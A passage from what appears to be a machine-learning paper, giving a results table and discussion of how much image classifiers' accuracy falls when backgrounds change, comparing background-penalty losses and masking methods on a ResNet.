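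| Attention guided by a vision-language model (GALS) | 82.43 | 75.21 | 7.22 |
| Penalty on supporting evidence from the background (EBL) | 82.72 | 75.79 | 6.93 |
| Masks applied to images or features (CFA) | 79.54 | 73.48 | 6.06 |
| Training on objects only | 80.70 | 75.49 | 5.21 |
| Penalty on all evidence from the background | 81.25 | 76.84 | 4.41 |

ABN and CFA differ by 0.4 points in accuracy on ordinary photographs, but by 4.8 points in how far their accuracy falls. Three runs of each method gave nearly identical accuracies, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. With the new loss, the fall is 3.2 points smaller than with the ordinary one, but accuracy on ordinary photographs is 1.1 points lower. The fall also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.46 to 0.27, so the ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain the reduction either. The falls are smaller than those Piekarek and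 Szyc reported for comparable networks on ImageNet-BG, presumably because Setpal and Liu used a different selection of images, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

The new loss reduced the background's share of the evidence from 28% to 9%, a cut of about two thirds, but it reduced the fall in accuracy by only about two fifths. Some of the remaining fall must come from damage done by cutting out the objects, which no loss on the background can repair. The grid may also undercount the background evidence, because by the last layers of a ResNet each position combines information from a large part of the image. A position on the fish can therefore still respond to the water around it.
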